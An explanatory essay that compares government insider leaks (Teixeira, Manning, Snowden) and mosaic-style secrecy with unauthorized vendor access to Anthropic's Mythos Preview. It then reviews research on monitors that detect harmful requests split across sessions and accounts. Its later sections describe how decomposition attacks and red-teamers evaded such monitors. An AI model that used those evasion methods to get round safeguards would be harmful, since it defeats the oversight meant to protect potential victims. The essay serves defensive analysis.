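Every outside evaluator with access to a restricted model could share it with others. Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026, when members of an online forum reportedly got into Claude Mythos Preview with help from someone who worked for one of the company's contractors. The US government has faced it for much longer. Some of its biggest leaks came from people it had investigated, cleared and trained, including Jack Teixeira, a young man who repaired computers at an air base in Massachusetts.

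### A technician who read the intelligence

Jack Teixeira enlisted in the Air National Guard, a military reserve force, in September 2019, a few months after finishing high school. His title was Cyber Defense Operations Journeyman, but according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, he mainly maintained the classified workstations of the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base. Because that job was hard to do without coming near secrets, the government gave him a Top Secret clearance with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) in 2021.

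In early 2022, Teixeira began using a secure workstation to search for intelligence unrelated to repairs. He ran hundreds of these searches and shared what he found on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. He typed some of it into the chat and posted images of hundreds of documents, nearly all with visible classification markings. Some concerned the war in Ukraine and troop movements there. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023) states that he took documents home, photographed them, and encouraged other members to request material they wanted to see.

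Teixeira had the highest clearance level and SCI access, so checking his clearance against a document's classification did little to stop him. The need-to-know rule should have kept a technician from reading reports on Ukraine, but it depended on his own restraint and his colleagues' willingness to object.

The Air Force inspector general investigated the unit and found that its practices had made it harder to object when a technician looked at intelligence outside his job. Leaders encouraged support staff to attend intelligence briefings so that they would understand the purpose of their work. The briefings contained more than a technician needed, so afterwards nobody could be sure which secrets he had no need to know. The inspector general also found that people on the night shift sometimes worked alone for hours and that nobody monitored what they printed.

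### What his supervisors saw

Teixeira's superiors warned him twice to stop taking notes on classified intelligence and doing "deep dives" into it. The inspector general counted at least four security incidents that members of the unit failed to handle properly, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*. His supervisors knew that Teixeira, a technician, kept reading intelligence he didn't need, though they did not know he was posting anything.

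Some of Teixeira's colleagues knew more than they reported. The inspector general concluded that the unit could have shortened the leak by several months if they had come forward, according to *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. They may have been reluctant to ruin a young colleague's career over what looked like curiosity. Warning him was much easier for them, but it left his access unchanged.

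Government computers had logged Teixeira's activity. Prosecutors later cited his searches, and an audit found that he had been reading documents unrelated to his job since about February 2022. If a security officer had run the same audit after the first warning, they would have found months of searches about the war in Ukraine.

The original criminal complaint against Teixeira covered posts from about December 2022, but he had told other users that he started earlier. The Justice Department later put the start at about January 2022, which means he had been posting secrets for about 15 months when the FBI arrested him in April 2023.

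Even then, monitoring had not caught him. Members of the chat passed on the documents, which spread to other social media sites and eventually to pro-Russian military bloggers, according to GBH's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison* (2024). The government started looking for the source after the documents were circulating in public.

In March 2024, Teixeira pleaded guilty to six counts under the Espionage Act. Prosecutors asked for nearly 17 years in prison, and that November the judge gave him 15. She said it was unfortunate that others had not done more to stop him. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison* reports that before the sentencing he also agreed to resolve separate military charges of obstructing justice and disobeying a lawful order. The Air National Guard took action against 15 people for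 neglecting their duties and removed the wing's commander.

The background check had not kept him out either. In 2018 his high school suspended him after a classmate heard him talk about Molotov cocktails and guns at school, and the local police refused him a firearms card because of it. Teixeira said he had been discussing a video game. When he applied for the card again in 2020, he cited his position of trust in the US government as a reason to trust him with a gun. The school incident was a cause for concern, but many teenagers say alarming things and never leak documents. His behavior at work after he received his clearance was a far better warning.

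### What he had in common with Manning and Snowden

Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden had opportunities similar to Teixeira's, though they leaked far more and for different reasons. Both wanted to expose what they saw as government wrongdoing, and many people regard them as whistleblowers. According to the Justice Department, Teixeira wanted to impress friends online.

| Leaker | Job | What the job made possible | How the leak came to light |
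|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning, 2010 | Army intelligence analyst in Iraq | Reading a shared network that held diplomatic cables from around the world | She confided in someone online, who told the authorities |
| Edward Snowden, 2013 | Contractor at the NSA, earlier a system administrator | Copying other people's files | Journalists published the documents, and he named himself |
| Jack Teixeira, 2022–23 | Computer technician | Searching Top Secret intelligence | The documents spread to public websites |

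Manning's case shows how broad access to classified networks had become. Agencies had widened access after the September 11 attacks, and the State Department had put its cables on a Secret-level network that the military used worldwide. Manning, an analyst at a base near Baghdad, had good reason to read reports about Iraqi militias, but she could also read a cable about Iceland's banking dispute, which she leaked. She carried much of the material out on rewritable CDs.

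Snowden's access came partly from his administrator rights. Administrators have to move files, make backups and fix accounts, so one who copies many documents may appear to be doing routine work. After the leak, NSA director Keith Alexander announced that the agency would require two people for certain administrative tasks and cut the number of system administrators by about 90 percent.

Teixeira had a support job and access to a network full of other people's intelligence, so both weaknesses applied to him. The government had supposedly been paying attention to the third weakness, poor monitoring, since 2011, when President Obama responded to Manning's leak by ordering agencies to set up programs to detect insider threats. Snowden began copying documents soon afterwards, and Teixeira started a decade later. Agencies had plenty of time to collect the records, but monitoring also requires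 people who read them and are willing to act.

No agency discovered any of the three leaks by noticing unusual activity on its network. Judging the agencies by these cases is a little unfair, since a leak that monitoring stops on the first day rarely makes the news, but monitoring did miss three very large leaks.

Returning to the narrow access of the 1990s would bring back the failures that preceded September 11. Mary, the FBI analyst who found the cables about Khalid al Mihdhar, was reading old files in her free time, and a crude alarm for unusual reading might have flagged her. But she would have had a good answer if a supervisor had asked what she was doing, whereas Teixeira had none. The 9/11 Commission had wanted agencies to record who asked for what when they opened their databases, and such a record lets supervisors see whom to question. Teixeira's superiors did, in effect, question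 him, but they then left him at the same workstation.

### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and restricted it to members of Project Glasswing. The company named 12 launch partners, including itself, and gave access to about 40 other organizations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

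Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through the computer systems that one of its vendors used for Anthropic's work. It said it had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond those systems or affected Anthropic's own. It did not name the vendor or say whether it had cut off the group's access.

The remaining details come from press reports, mainly from Bloomberg's unnamed source. The group used a Discord channel devoted to finding unreleased AI models and tried several approaches before one worked, according to VKTR. One member reportedly worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group combined that person's credentials with information from a data breach at another company to help work out where to find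 the model.

Bloomberg had good evidence for its central claim because members of the group showed its reporters screenshots and used the model in front of them. The group's account of its own conduct is harder to check. The group told Bloomberg it was curious, meant no harm, and had used Mythos for tasks such as building simple websites. It reportedly avoided offensive cyber work to escape notice. A member also said the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

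Accounts of the incident disagree on some dates. *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* (Schappert, 2026) puts the break-in on the day of the model's debut, in February. February must be a mistake, because the debut was in April, and the group gave April 7 as the date, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026) dates Anthropic's confirmation to Tuesday, April 21, while CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* dates it to the following day. The company may have answered the two outlets on different days.

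The public learned of the access because the group wanted to show it off. Anthropic may have noticed something privately, but it had not stopped the group by the time Bloomberg published. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, wrote two days after Bloomberg's report that the group still had access. David Lindner, the security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told the same reporter that if a random Discord forum could get in, China must already have done so. Lindner was guessing, but Anthropic would have been wise to consider the possibility, because a foreign intelligence service would not have shown its access to a journalist.

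Public debate about the restricted release concentrated on which organizations Anthropic had chosen for Glasswing. But the group apparently got in through a supplier that tested models, and suppliers need access before any customer does. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reasonably calls the incident a failure of vendor security as much as of Anthropic's governance of its models. Anthropic, though, chose the vendor and decided what the vendor's staff could access.

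The restricted release was still useful. It limited unauthorized use to a handful of people, when millions could have used the model after a general release, and it gave the partners time to repair software before most attackers had anything comparable.

### What can be taken back

A Justice Department official said after the guilty plea that Teixeira had enabled hundreds of members of his chat groups, some of them clearly abroad, to spread the secrets further. Each member could save a copy, so the government could not retrieve all the documents by arresting Teixeira. It also could not undo what the Russian military had learned from any reports about Ukraine it had read.

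The Discord group had only a connection to Mythos. The model stayed on computers that Anthropic or its vendor controlled, and either company could have ended the connection by canceling the credentials. The group would then have kept only what the model had already written, which the group said included some websites.

If the group had asked for exploits, it would have kept those too. An exploit can do damage within minutes, but it stops working on any machine whose owner has repaired the flaw. Defenders can recover from a leaked exploit if they know which flaw it uses, which the developer's records may show. There is no comparable fix when a leaked report puts an informant's name on the internet.

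This advantage disappears if someone copies the model's weights. A thief with enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer can neither see the requests nor switch the model off. Nobody can recall stolen weights, just as nobody can recall the documents Teixeira leaked, and the weights may be worse because they can keep producing new answers. None of the reports suggests that the Discord group obtained Mythos's weights.

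Because of this difference, a quick response may also prevent more harm when someone gains access to a model than when a document leaks. Most of the harm from a leaked document may follow from the first copy. Someone with access to a model can ask it new questions every day, so ending that access after two days prevents nearly all the questions they would have asked over two months. If Anthropic had found the group on April 8, it would have prevented about 13 of the 14 days of use before Bloomberg's story.

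### Records that the leaker can't destroy

When Teixeira realized people might come looking for him, he told another user to "delete all messages" and to pass the instruction on. The Discord server he administered disappeared. Investigators found a smashed tablet, laptop and game console in the dumpster at his home. Prosecutors argued that he was trying to prevent the government from finding out what he had taken and who had received it.

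A person who uses a model without permission can destroy their own devices, but not the developer's records of their requests. Those records can be very complete. In *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Stan (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts that year and identified four cybersecurity evaluations, all built by one outside partner, in which its models had reached the open internet. An agency could not run a similar search on everything its employees had photographed or told a friend.

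The search was retrospective, however, like the audit of Teixeira's computer. It helps a company find out what happened, but it prevents harm only if someone runs it early enough. An investigator also needs transcripts to search, and some customers do not want Anthropic to keep theirs. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention. The monitoring can catch a suspicious request when it arrives, but an investigator who later learns of a new kind of misuse can't check earlier requests for it if nobody kept the text.

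Records also identify the account being used more reliably than the person using it. If a stranger had sat down at Teixeira's workstation, someone in the unit would probably have asked who he was, but a model responds to anyone who has the credentials. In the Mythos case, records of the group's requests might at first have looked like one contractor doing an unusual amount of work.

### Access for sale

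Some people profit from this weakness by reselling access to AI models. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers were using such resold access.

Reselling access undermines vetting because the developer hasn't checked the people who use the account. Suppose a man in Leeds verifies his identity with a genuine passport, then sells time on his account to 30 strangers the developer knows nothing about. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid this kind of resale in their vetted programs, but someone who plans to break the rules will still agree to them.

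The developer can close the account, but the customers will probably look for another seller. In this respect, resold access resembles a leaked document more than the Mythos case does. Cutting off the whole supply can be hard even though any one account is easy to revoke. A developer can raise the price of resold access by making accounts harder to create and closing resellers' accounts faster.

Even if developers stopped resale entirely, attackers could still turn to open models, which anyone can download and run without an account.

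### Fewer people with access

Governments have learned a good deal from their insiders, and developers could use some of it. Cutting the number of people with access is the simplest measure, and its effect is easy to calculate. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *p* of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose *p*, the chance that a given person leaks in a year, is one in 10,000, which would make these people very trustworthy. With 100 people, the chance of a leak is about 1 percent a year. With 1,000 it is about 10 percent, and with 5,000 it is 39 percent. This *p* is invented, and real leaks are not independent, because a unit with careless supervisors will have more. But the calculation helps explain why Lindner, who estimated that thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access, said a Mythos leak "was bound to happen".

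This measure would also work well for administrators of AI systems. An engineer who maintains the servers that run a model needs to know whether they are working, but doesn't need permission to query the model or copy its weights. Separating those permissions would correct the mistake that let Teixeira search for intelligence when his job was to maintain computer systems. The NSA's rule that two people must approve certain tasks would also suit any operation that moves the weights.

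It carries over less well to evaluators. A tester has to use the model, often before its filters are ready, and a developer that admits fewer testers will learn less about what the model can do. Anthropic can limit which models each tester can use and for how long. If the Discord member did reach several unreleased models, as claimed, the limits in this vendor's environment were probably too loose.

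### Checking the need for each request

An agency could have caught Teixeira by comparing his searches with his job. A technician with no repair ticket related to Ukraine has no obvious reason to read about Ukraine, so the agency would not have had to understand the intelligence to spot the mismatch. Developers can make this comparison more easily because every request already passes through their software. They could require testers to state their project and have a classifier check whether each request fits it.

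A check on need would catch some misuse that ordinary safeguards miss. A safeguard classifier looks for dangerous content, and a simple website has none. But building websites all week is odd for a contractor assigned to test a model for cyber risks. The Discord group reportedly avoided offensive work so that it wouldn't attract attention, and a check on need might have flagged the group for that reason.

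The check would work best for people with narrow assignments. A company that gives Mythos to its programmers expects them to do many kinds of work, so almost any request would fit their assignments. Users can also write a false project description, and someone who steals a penetration tester's account will make the same requests as the tester. Few employees would want to explain themselves before each question. Developers should probably start with their own contractors and with unreleased models, where assignments are specific and there are few users.

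### Noticing unusual behavior

Anomaly detection means learning what a user normally does and raising an alarm when that behavior changes. Manning and Snowden copied huge numbers of files, and Teixeira ran hundreds of searches outside his field. Borrowed accounts produce different signs. Two people in distant cities may use one account at once, and a reseller's account may contain a Portuguese essay, a tax question and an attack on a Polish web server within ten minutes.

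Legitimate accounts can look much like stolen ones. A hospital may run its chatbot through one account, and thousands of patients will ask it unrelated questions in a dozen languages. Since legitimate accounts greatly outnumber stolen ones, most alarms will be false, as they are for filters that block dangerous requests. A false alarm does less harm if the developer asks the customer a question or requires a new sign-in instead of refusing the request.

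A patient intruder can also keep their usage within the normal range. The Discord group had used the model from the day of its announcement, so if the contractor's account was new to Mythos, the developer had no earlier behavior to compare it with and would have had to use other testers' accounts as the baseline.

Teixeira's unit had a different problem, because people there noticed the anomaly themselves and twice told him to stop. Developers need a rule for what happens after an alarm, ideally applied by someone outside the user's team. A reasonable default would be to suspend access for a day while an investigator reads the transcripts. An innocent contractor would lose a day's work, which is much less serious than what an airman suspected of espionage would face.

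### Vetting contractors and their systems

Governments have invested more in background checks than in any other control, but checks would probably add the least here. Manning, Snowden and Teixeira had all passed one. Investigators look for debts, foreign ties and a criminal past, which are sensible signs of someone who might sell secrets to a foreign power but much poorer signs of someone who will break the rules for a cause or to impress people on the internet. A developer that relies on its contractors' employment checks will have even less information. Checks are still worthwhile because they can keep out people with obvious problems, and people who know their employer has verified their identity may be less likely to lend their accounts casually.

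Vetting the contractor's computer systems looks more promising. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security firm Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture and policies fail". He is right that a rule against sharing credentials is weak on its own, though he overstates the contrast, since somebody has to decide on a policy before engineers can build it in. A developer can bind credentials to a physical key and a particular computer, so that they are useless to a friend in a chat room. It can also make the model unreachable from anywhere else, so that someone who correctly guesses its location still can't use it.

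Intelligence agencies do something similar when they set one standard for every SCIF and inspect each one before anyone brings secrets inside. A developer could likewise refuse to provide a model until it has tested the vendor's environment, and could run the environment itself if the vendor can't meet the standard. The vendor's staff might still photograph a screen or let a friend sit beside them, but they could no longer give a whole forum continuous use of the model without handing over a laptop.

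## Secrets assembled from permitted information: the 1979 hydrogen bomb article and AI answers

Jack Teixeira needed a clearance to reach the documents he leaked, and the Discord group needed a contractor's credentials to reach Mythos. Controls on people and accounts are much less effective against someone who pieces together a secret from information they are allowed to have. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb whose author said he had done this.

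### Howard Morland's article

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, asked freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He had no clearance and had never had access to classified weapons documents. Over six months he read public sources and, with the Department of Energy's permission, visited weapons plants and interviewed government employees. He usually told people what he was working on. Some of the employees may have let classified ideas slip. The department classified some of Morland's questions after a congressman sent them in.

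Morland ended up with a description of how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors sent it to the department in February 1979 and asked officials to check its accuracy. The officials replied that a significant part of it was Restricted Data, the legal category for information about nuclear weapons, and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

Ordinary classification rules apply to information that the government owns or controls, so they were a poor fit for the article. The Atomic Energy Act has no such limit. Lawyers describe weapons data under the act as "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment anyone writes it down.

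In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren summarized the government's claim that it could censor even public information if, once "drawn together, synthesized and collated", the information threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm to the country. The government also said that the core of the article had never appeared in print. The magazine answered that any diligent person could find the same material and that other countries already had it or could get it.

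Warren sided with the government and issued an injunction in late March, the first of its kind by an American court as far as he knew. He found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public and was more accurate and complete than anything in the open literature. He did not think anyone could build a bomb from it, since that takes a large industry and many scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-size country avoid failed approaches and build one sooner. He reasoned that the damage to press freedom from a mistaken injunction could be corrected later, whereas mistakenly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war.

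Because Warren found that some of the concepts were new, he did not have to decide whether the government may suppress a compilation of entirely public information. He did point out how much skill it takes to recognize which facts matter, ask the right questions and guess well. His example was G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph available to any reader of *Life* magazine.

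### Why the government gave up

By going to court, the government in effect confirmed that Morland's account was substantially correct, which readers could not have known from the article alone. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory complained about this in a letter to a senator. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but a student newspaper in Berkeley printed it anyway. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union also found two government reports with detailed weapons information on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified them by mistake, and Warren ruled that the mistake had not put them in the public domain.

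Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote to another senator describing how much he had worked out from public sources. His letter included his own design. The government obtained an order against the Berkeley newspaper, but a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published the letter on September 16.

The government then dropped its case, saying there was nothing left to protect. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue. No higher court ruled on the injunction, which had lasted about six months.

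Hansen had not seen Morland's article, and his own design was not as good. Even so, he is the best evidence that the injunction could not have worked for long, because two unusually persistent amateurs had independently covered much of the same ground using public information. But there is also evidence that many others had failed with such information. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had challenged his graduate students for years to design a hydrogen bomb, and none had succeeded. Warren also noted that only five countries had the weapon, some 26 years after the first American test.

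### Three physicists and the open literature

The government had already tested how close someone could get to a nuclear weapon design using only public information, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2025). In spring 1964, Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California asked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon without using classified information. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Officials wanted to know whether a government with limited resources could design a weapon this way, and they called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb.

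The physicists could use published literature and unclassified help with computing. They had to put every message to the supervising committee in writing, because they might have learned from a raised eyebrow that they were on the right track. The laboratory still got them clearances, since the law would treat anything they designed as secret.

The laboratory had expected the work to take one year, but it took nearly three. Dobson and Selden then had to give a round of briefings before they learned whether they had succeeded. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

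They never built it, though, and obtaining the nuclear material is still the biggest obstacle for any country that wants a bomb. The three were also unusual, because they ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, could use a weapons laboratory's computers, and knew from the start that a bomb was possible. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not.

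When the Department of Energy released parts of the reports, its reviewers withheld the list of unclassified publications that the physicists had used. Any reader could find these works in a library, but the list would tell a would-be designer which ones to read, and the physicists must have spent much of their three years finding that out.

### Classifying the whole but not the parts

Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's executive order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals a connection that meets the usual standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the same wording from the previous order. NASA's regulation, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* (2013), explains that the items must already exist and be unclassified.

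An air base, for example, might order extra fuel, cancel its mechanics' leave and book hotel rooms near an airfield abroad. Dozens of clerks need the unclassified records of these steps to do their jobs. A spreadsheet that puts the three facts side by side could reveal where and when a squadron will deploy. Under the rule, the clerks can keep using their records, but the officer with the spreadsheet must treat it as Secret.

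Classifying the spreadsheet only helps if an adversary can't easily make the same one. If all three facts are on public websites, classifying the government's copy mostly keeps it from other officials. It may be better to classify the item that reveals the plan, probably the hotel booking. But then the clerk who books hotels needs a clearance, and the agency starts to over-classify.

The growth of computer networks has made dangerous combinations of unclassified information harder to foresee. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Navy told its staff to consider compilations when they update classification guides, because its networks hold and transmit so much data. A guide can cover only the combinations its writers have thought of, and a hundred unclassified items can form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

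### Mosaic theory in court

Government lawyers use a broader version of this idea, called mosaic theory, in lawsuits under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Under the theory, an agency may withhold a harmless-looking record because an adversary could combine it with other pieces. Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”* gives David Pozen's definition, that items of little or no use by themselves can become significant in combination. Pozen wrote the first detailed study of the theory as a Yale law student in 2005. The theory was popular with the Reagan administration, according to WNYC Studios' *Sum of its parts*, and agencies argued it more forcefully after the September 11 attacks.

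The mosaic theory is plainly true as a description of intelligence work. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) observes that it becomes controversial when the government uses it as an argument.

Pozen objected that agencies applied the theory in a way that nobody could disprove. If a judge sees no danger in a document, that doesn't count against the agency, because the theory predicts that the document will look harmless. The agency can also decline to name the other pieces of information, since naming them might help an adversary. An agency could justify withholding even a trivial document this way. Pozen accepted that the theory was essentially valid, but he wanted judges to examine such claims much more closely.

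An agency could test its claim and give a judge the results to examine. The FBI once tried something similar. In a 2019 opinion, Judge Williams recalled that the bureau's director, William Webster, published an article in 1982 about Operation Mosaic, a test concerning innocuous-looking information released under the act. For a disputed record, an agency could give one group of analysts the public material and another group the same material plus the record, then see whether the second group gets closer to the secret. The Nth Country Experiment was a slow, expensive test of a similar kind.

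### Aggregation and inference

Database designers have had to be more precise than lawyers about how permitted information becomes a secret. *NCSC Technical Report*, written by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US government's National Computer Security Center, distinguishes between inference and aggregation. Inference means deducing a forbidden fact from permitted ones. Aggregation concerns a collection that officials classify at a higher level than any item in it, a definition taken from Lunt's *Aggregation and Inference* (1989).

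A classic example of aggregation is an intelligence agency's phone book, which is classified as a whole even though each entry is unclassified. Somebody who collects every entry has the classified book without needing to deduce anything.

Inference needs a step of reasoning. Suppose a company shows its staff average salaries but not individual ones. A department of ten has an average of $50,000, and after a new colleague joins, the average is $51,000. The total has risen from $500,000 to $561,000, so the new colleague earns $61,000, a figure the database never displayed. *Secure Databases*, by Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, examines how hard it is to protect a database against users who combine the answers to a series of questions in this way.

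The two problems often occur together. An agency that classifies its phone book is probably worried about what a reader could infer from it, such as how many people work in each office. Ashby and colleagues complain that rules about collections often fail to say which fact they protect. Unless that fact is named, nobody can say how many entries make a secret. The Army classified its full list of units but not the information about each one, and it was hard to get anyone to decide how long a partial list could be and still be unclassified. Some researchers consider rules based on the size of a collection fundamentally unsound.

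A rule is easier to apply when it names the secret. A company that wants to hide who earns what can protect the link between names and salaries in its database and leave both lists open. In *Aggregation in Relational Databases*, Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994) argued that designers should be able to identify specific secrets in a database and guard each one against the release of too much related data. This would also partly answer Pozen's objection, because a judge can test a claim about a specific secret.

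Inference remains difficult to prevent even then, because people bring their own knowledge. Many researchers simplified the problem by assuming that users know only what is in the database. Taylor could have defeated a system built on that assumption by using information from *Life*.

### A secret with 256 options

A language model can give answers that its disclosure policy permits individually but that together reveal something the policy prohibits. A harmless example shows which kinds of limits can prevent this.

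A company has chosen one of 256 towns for its new headquarters and wants to surprise its staff. Its AI assistant knows which town it is and will answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it is on the coast or has a university. Assume that each new answer rules out half of the remaining towns. After *k* different answers, the number left is

256 ÷ 2ᵏ.

One answer leaves 128 towns, four leave 16, and eight leave only the right one.

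The company decides that the assistant must leave at least 16 possibilities. It could apply that limit to each answer separately, to all the answers one user receives, or to all the answers anyone receives.

| Where the limit applies | One user asks for the name | One user asks eight questions | Two users ask four different questions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer | Blocked | Town revealed | Town revealed |
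| Each user's answers | Blocked | Blocked after four | Town revealed |
| Everyone's answers | Blocked | Blocked after four | Blocked after four in total |

The per-answer limit stops only a direct question about the town, since each of the eight answers alone would leave 128 possible towns. The per-user limit leaves an employee working alone with 16. But if Ana and Ben each ask four different questions and share the answers, they can identify the town. Lowering the limit to two answers each would only mean that four people had to cooperate instead of two.

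The combined limit on everyone's answers works even if people share what they learn, but after the first four questions, the assistant can't give a new answer to anyone, including the manager who has to hire the moving vans. It can still repeat the first four answers, because repeating them doesn't rule out any more possibilities.

Refusals can also reveal information. If Ana asks "Is it Leeds?" and the assistant refuses only when the true answer is yes, she can infer the answer from the refusal. To prevent this, the assistant has to refuse whenever either possible answer would break the limit. The assistant also can't know what Ana has learned elsewhere. If she has heard that the chief executive insists on a town with an airport, and that rules out half the list, she starts with 128 towns, and four answers leave her with eight.

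AI developers rarely know as much as this company does. Nobody can list every option for a piece of dangerous know-how or count how many an answer rules out, so researchers have had to design defenses that rely on rougher signs in a history of requests.

### Tracking what one user has received

The simplest defense of this kind is to check a user's last few requests together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that this worked well against users who sent mostly harmful requests. But because the check covers only recent requests, it can miss a few harmful ones scattered among many harmless ones. The paper therefore also tested storing each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and judging those together. This improved detection, and the system refused further requests from anyone it flagged.

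Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, track what the user has received instead. Experts first break each kind of attack into the components it requires, much as a classification guide breaks a subject into facts. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's answers and marks which components they supplied. The result for session *j* is a row of ones and zeros, *v*ⱼ, and the user's inventory is

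V = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *v*ₙ,

where ∨ means that a component counts as supplied if any session supplied it. With four components, a session that scores 1000 and a later one that scores 0100 give 1100. Repeating the first session changes nothing, and neither do a hundred harmless ones. The system flags the user when the inventory contains a chosen share of the components for any attack.

The model that fills in the inventory doesn't read the user's requests, which makes it harder to fool. A user's claim to be a student with a class project, for example, doesn't change what the answer contained.

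Isak and Dressman compared three methods on 336 test histories:

| What the detector judges | Attacks caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 72.0% | 94.5% |
| The inventory of components | 75.0% | about 95.5% |

Looking at the whole history made a big difference, while the inventory was only slightly better than the 20 messages. The inventory's advantage grew when the researchers filled the history with 25 copies of one session. The copies took up the 20 places, and the 20-message method's detection rate fell from 59 to 43 percent, while the inventory's fell from 73 to 66 percent.

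The false alarms are more worrying than the last column suggests. The published figures fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless histories. The inventory method wrongly flagged about six of the harmless ones, or 3.6 percent. At that rate, a service with a million innocent users would flag about 36,000 of them. The rate in ordinary use might be lower, because some of the "harmless" histories were failed attacks, which look more suspicious. Even so, most flags would probably be wrong, as they are for safeguard classifiers.

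A human reviewer should therefore be able to check a flag. The inventory lists the suspected attack and the components the user has. A developer that used it to restrict a user could justify the decision better than an agency that tells a judge a menu might reveal a secret when combined with other information.

Because each attack must be named in advance, the method also can't detect one that no expert has broken down. Isak and Dressman tested it on only two kinds of attack. It keeps a separate inventory for each user ID, so Ana and Ben would get past it.

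### Comparing requests from different accounts

Developers have good reason to worry about attackers who use several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 espionage campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 targets. The attackers had divided the work into innocent-looking tasks, and Anthropic uncovered the campaign after the fact by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Brown and colleagues wanted a monitor that could do this while an attack was under way.

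Their monitor first uses an ordinary safeguard to score how suspicious each request is. Software then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups it with similar requests from any account. If one request looks suspicious enough, or a group has gathered several moderately suspicious ones, a second language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Because this is rare, about 99 percent of traffic has almost no extra delay.

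The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks in harmless traffic and compared their monitor with an ordinary one that reads each conversation separately. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, their monitor caught 81 to 87 percent of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4 to 3.1 percent of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75 percent with a similar rate of false alarms.

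Both monitors did worse when there were a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one. Brown and colleagues' monitor caught 66 percent of attacks and the ordinary one caught 55 percent, each with false alarms in about 1.5 percent of harmless conversations. At that rate, either monitor would interrupt about 15,000 of every million harmless conversations. Attacks probably make up an even smaller share of real traffic, and Brown and colleagues found that their monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

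Six testers who could see the monitor's inner workings then attacked it for two months. They found ways to spread an attack across neighboring groups, and noticed that ambiguous requests stayed in the monitor's memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to reuse variations of the same trick after switching accounts. The researchers do not claim to have solved the problem, and a patient attacker can still partly succeed.

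Some services can't tell which requests come from the same person. *TwinGate* (2026), a defense for such services, checks each new request against everyone's past requests. It has to let through harmless users interested in the same subject as an attacker. According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), a service can't both rarely refuse harmless requests and protect strongly against persistent attackers unless it has some independent help, such as reliable links between accounts or authorization for a specific task.

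Vetted access can provide some of that help. A developer that has checked a hospital's security team knows that the team's 12 accounts belong together and roughly what they are for. It can track the combined information those accounts receive without guessing which users are working together.

### What monitoring costs in privacy

A developer using a per-answer filter can discard each request once the filter has checked it. A per-user limit requires the developer to keep some record of each person, and a cross-user limit requires comparing the conversations of people who may have no connection to each other.

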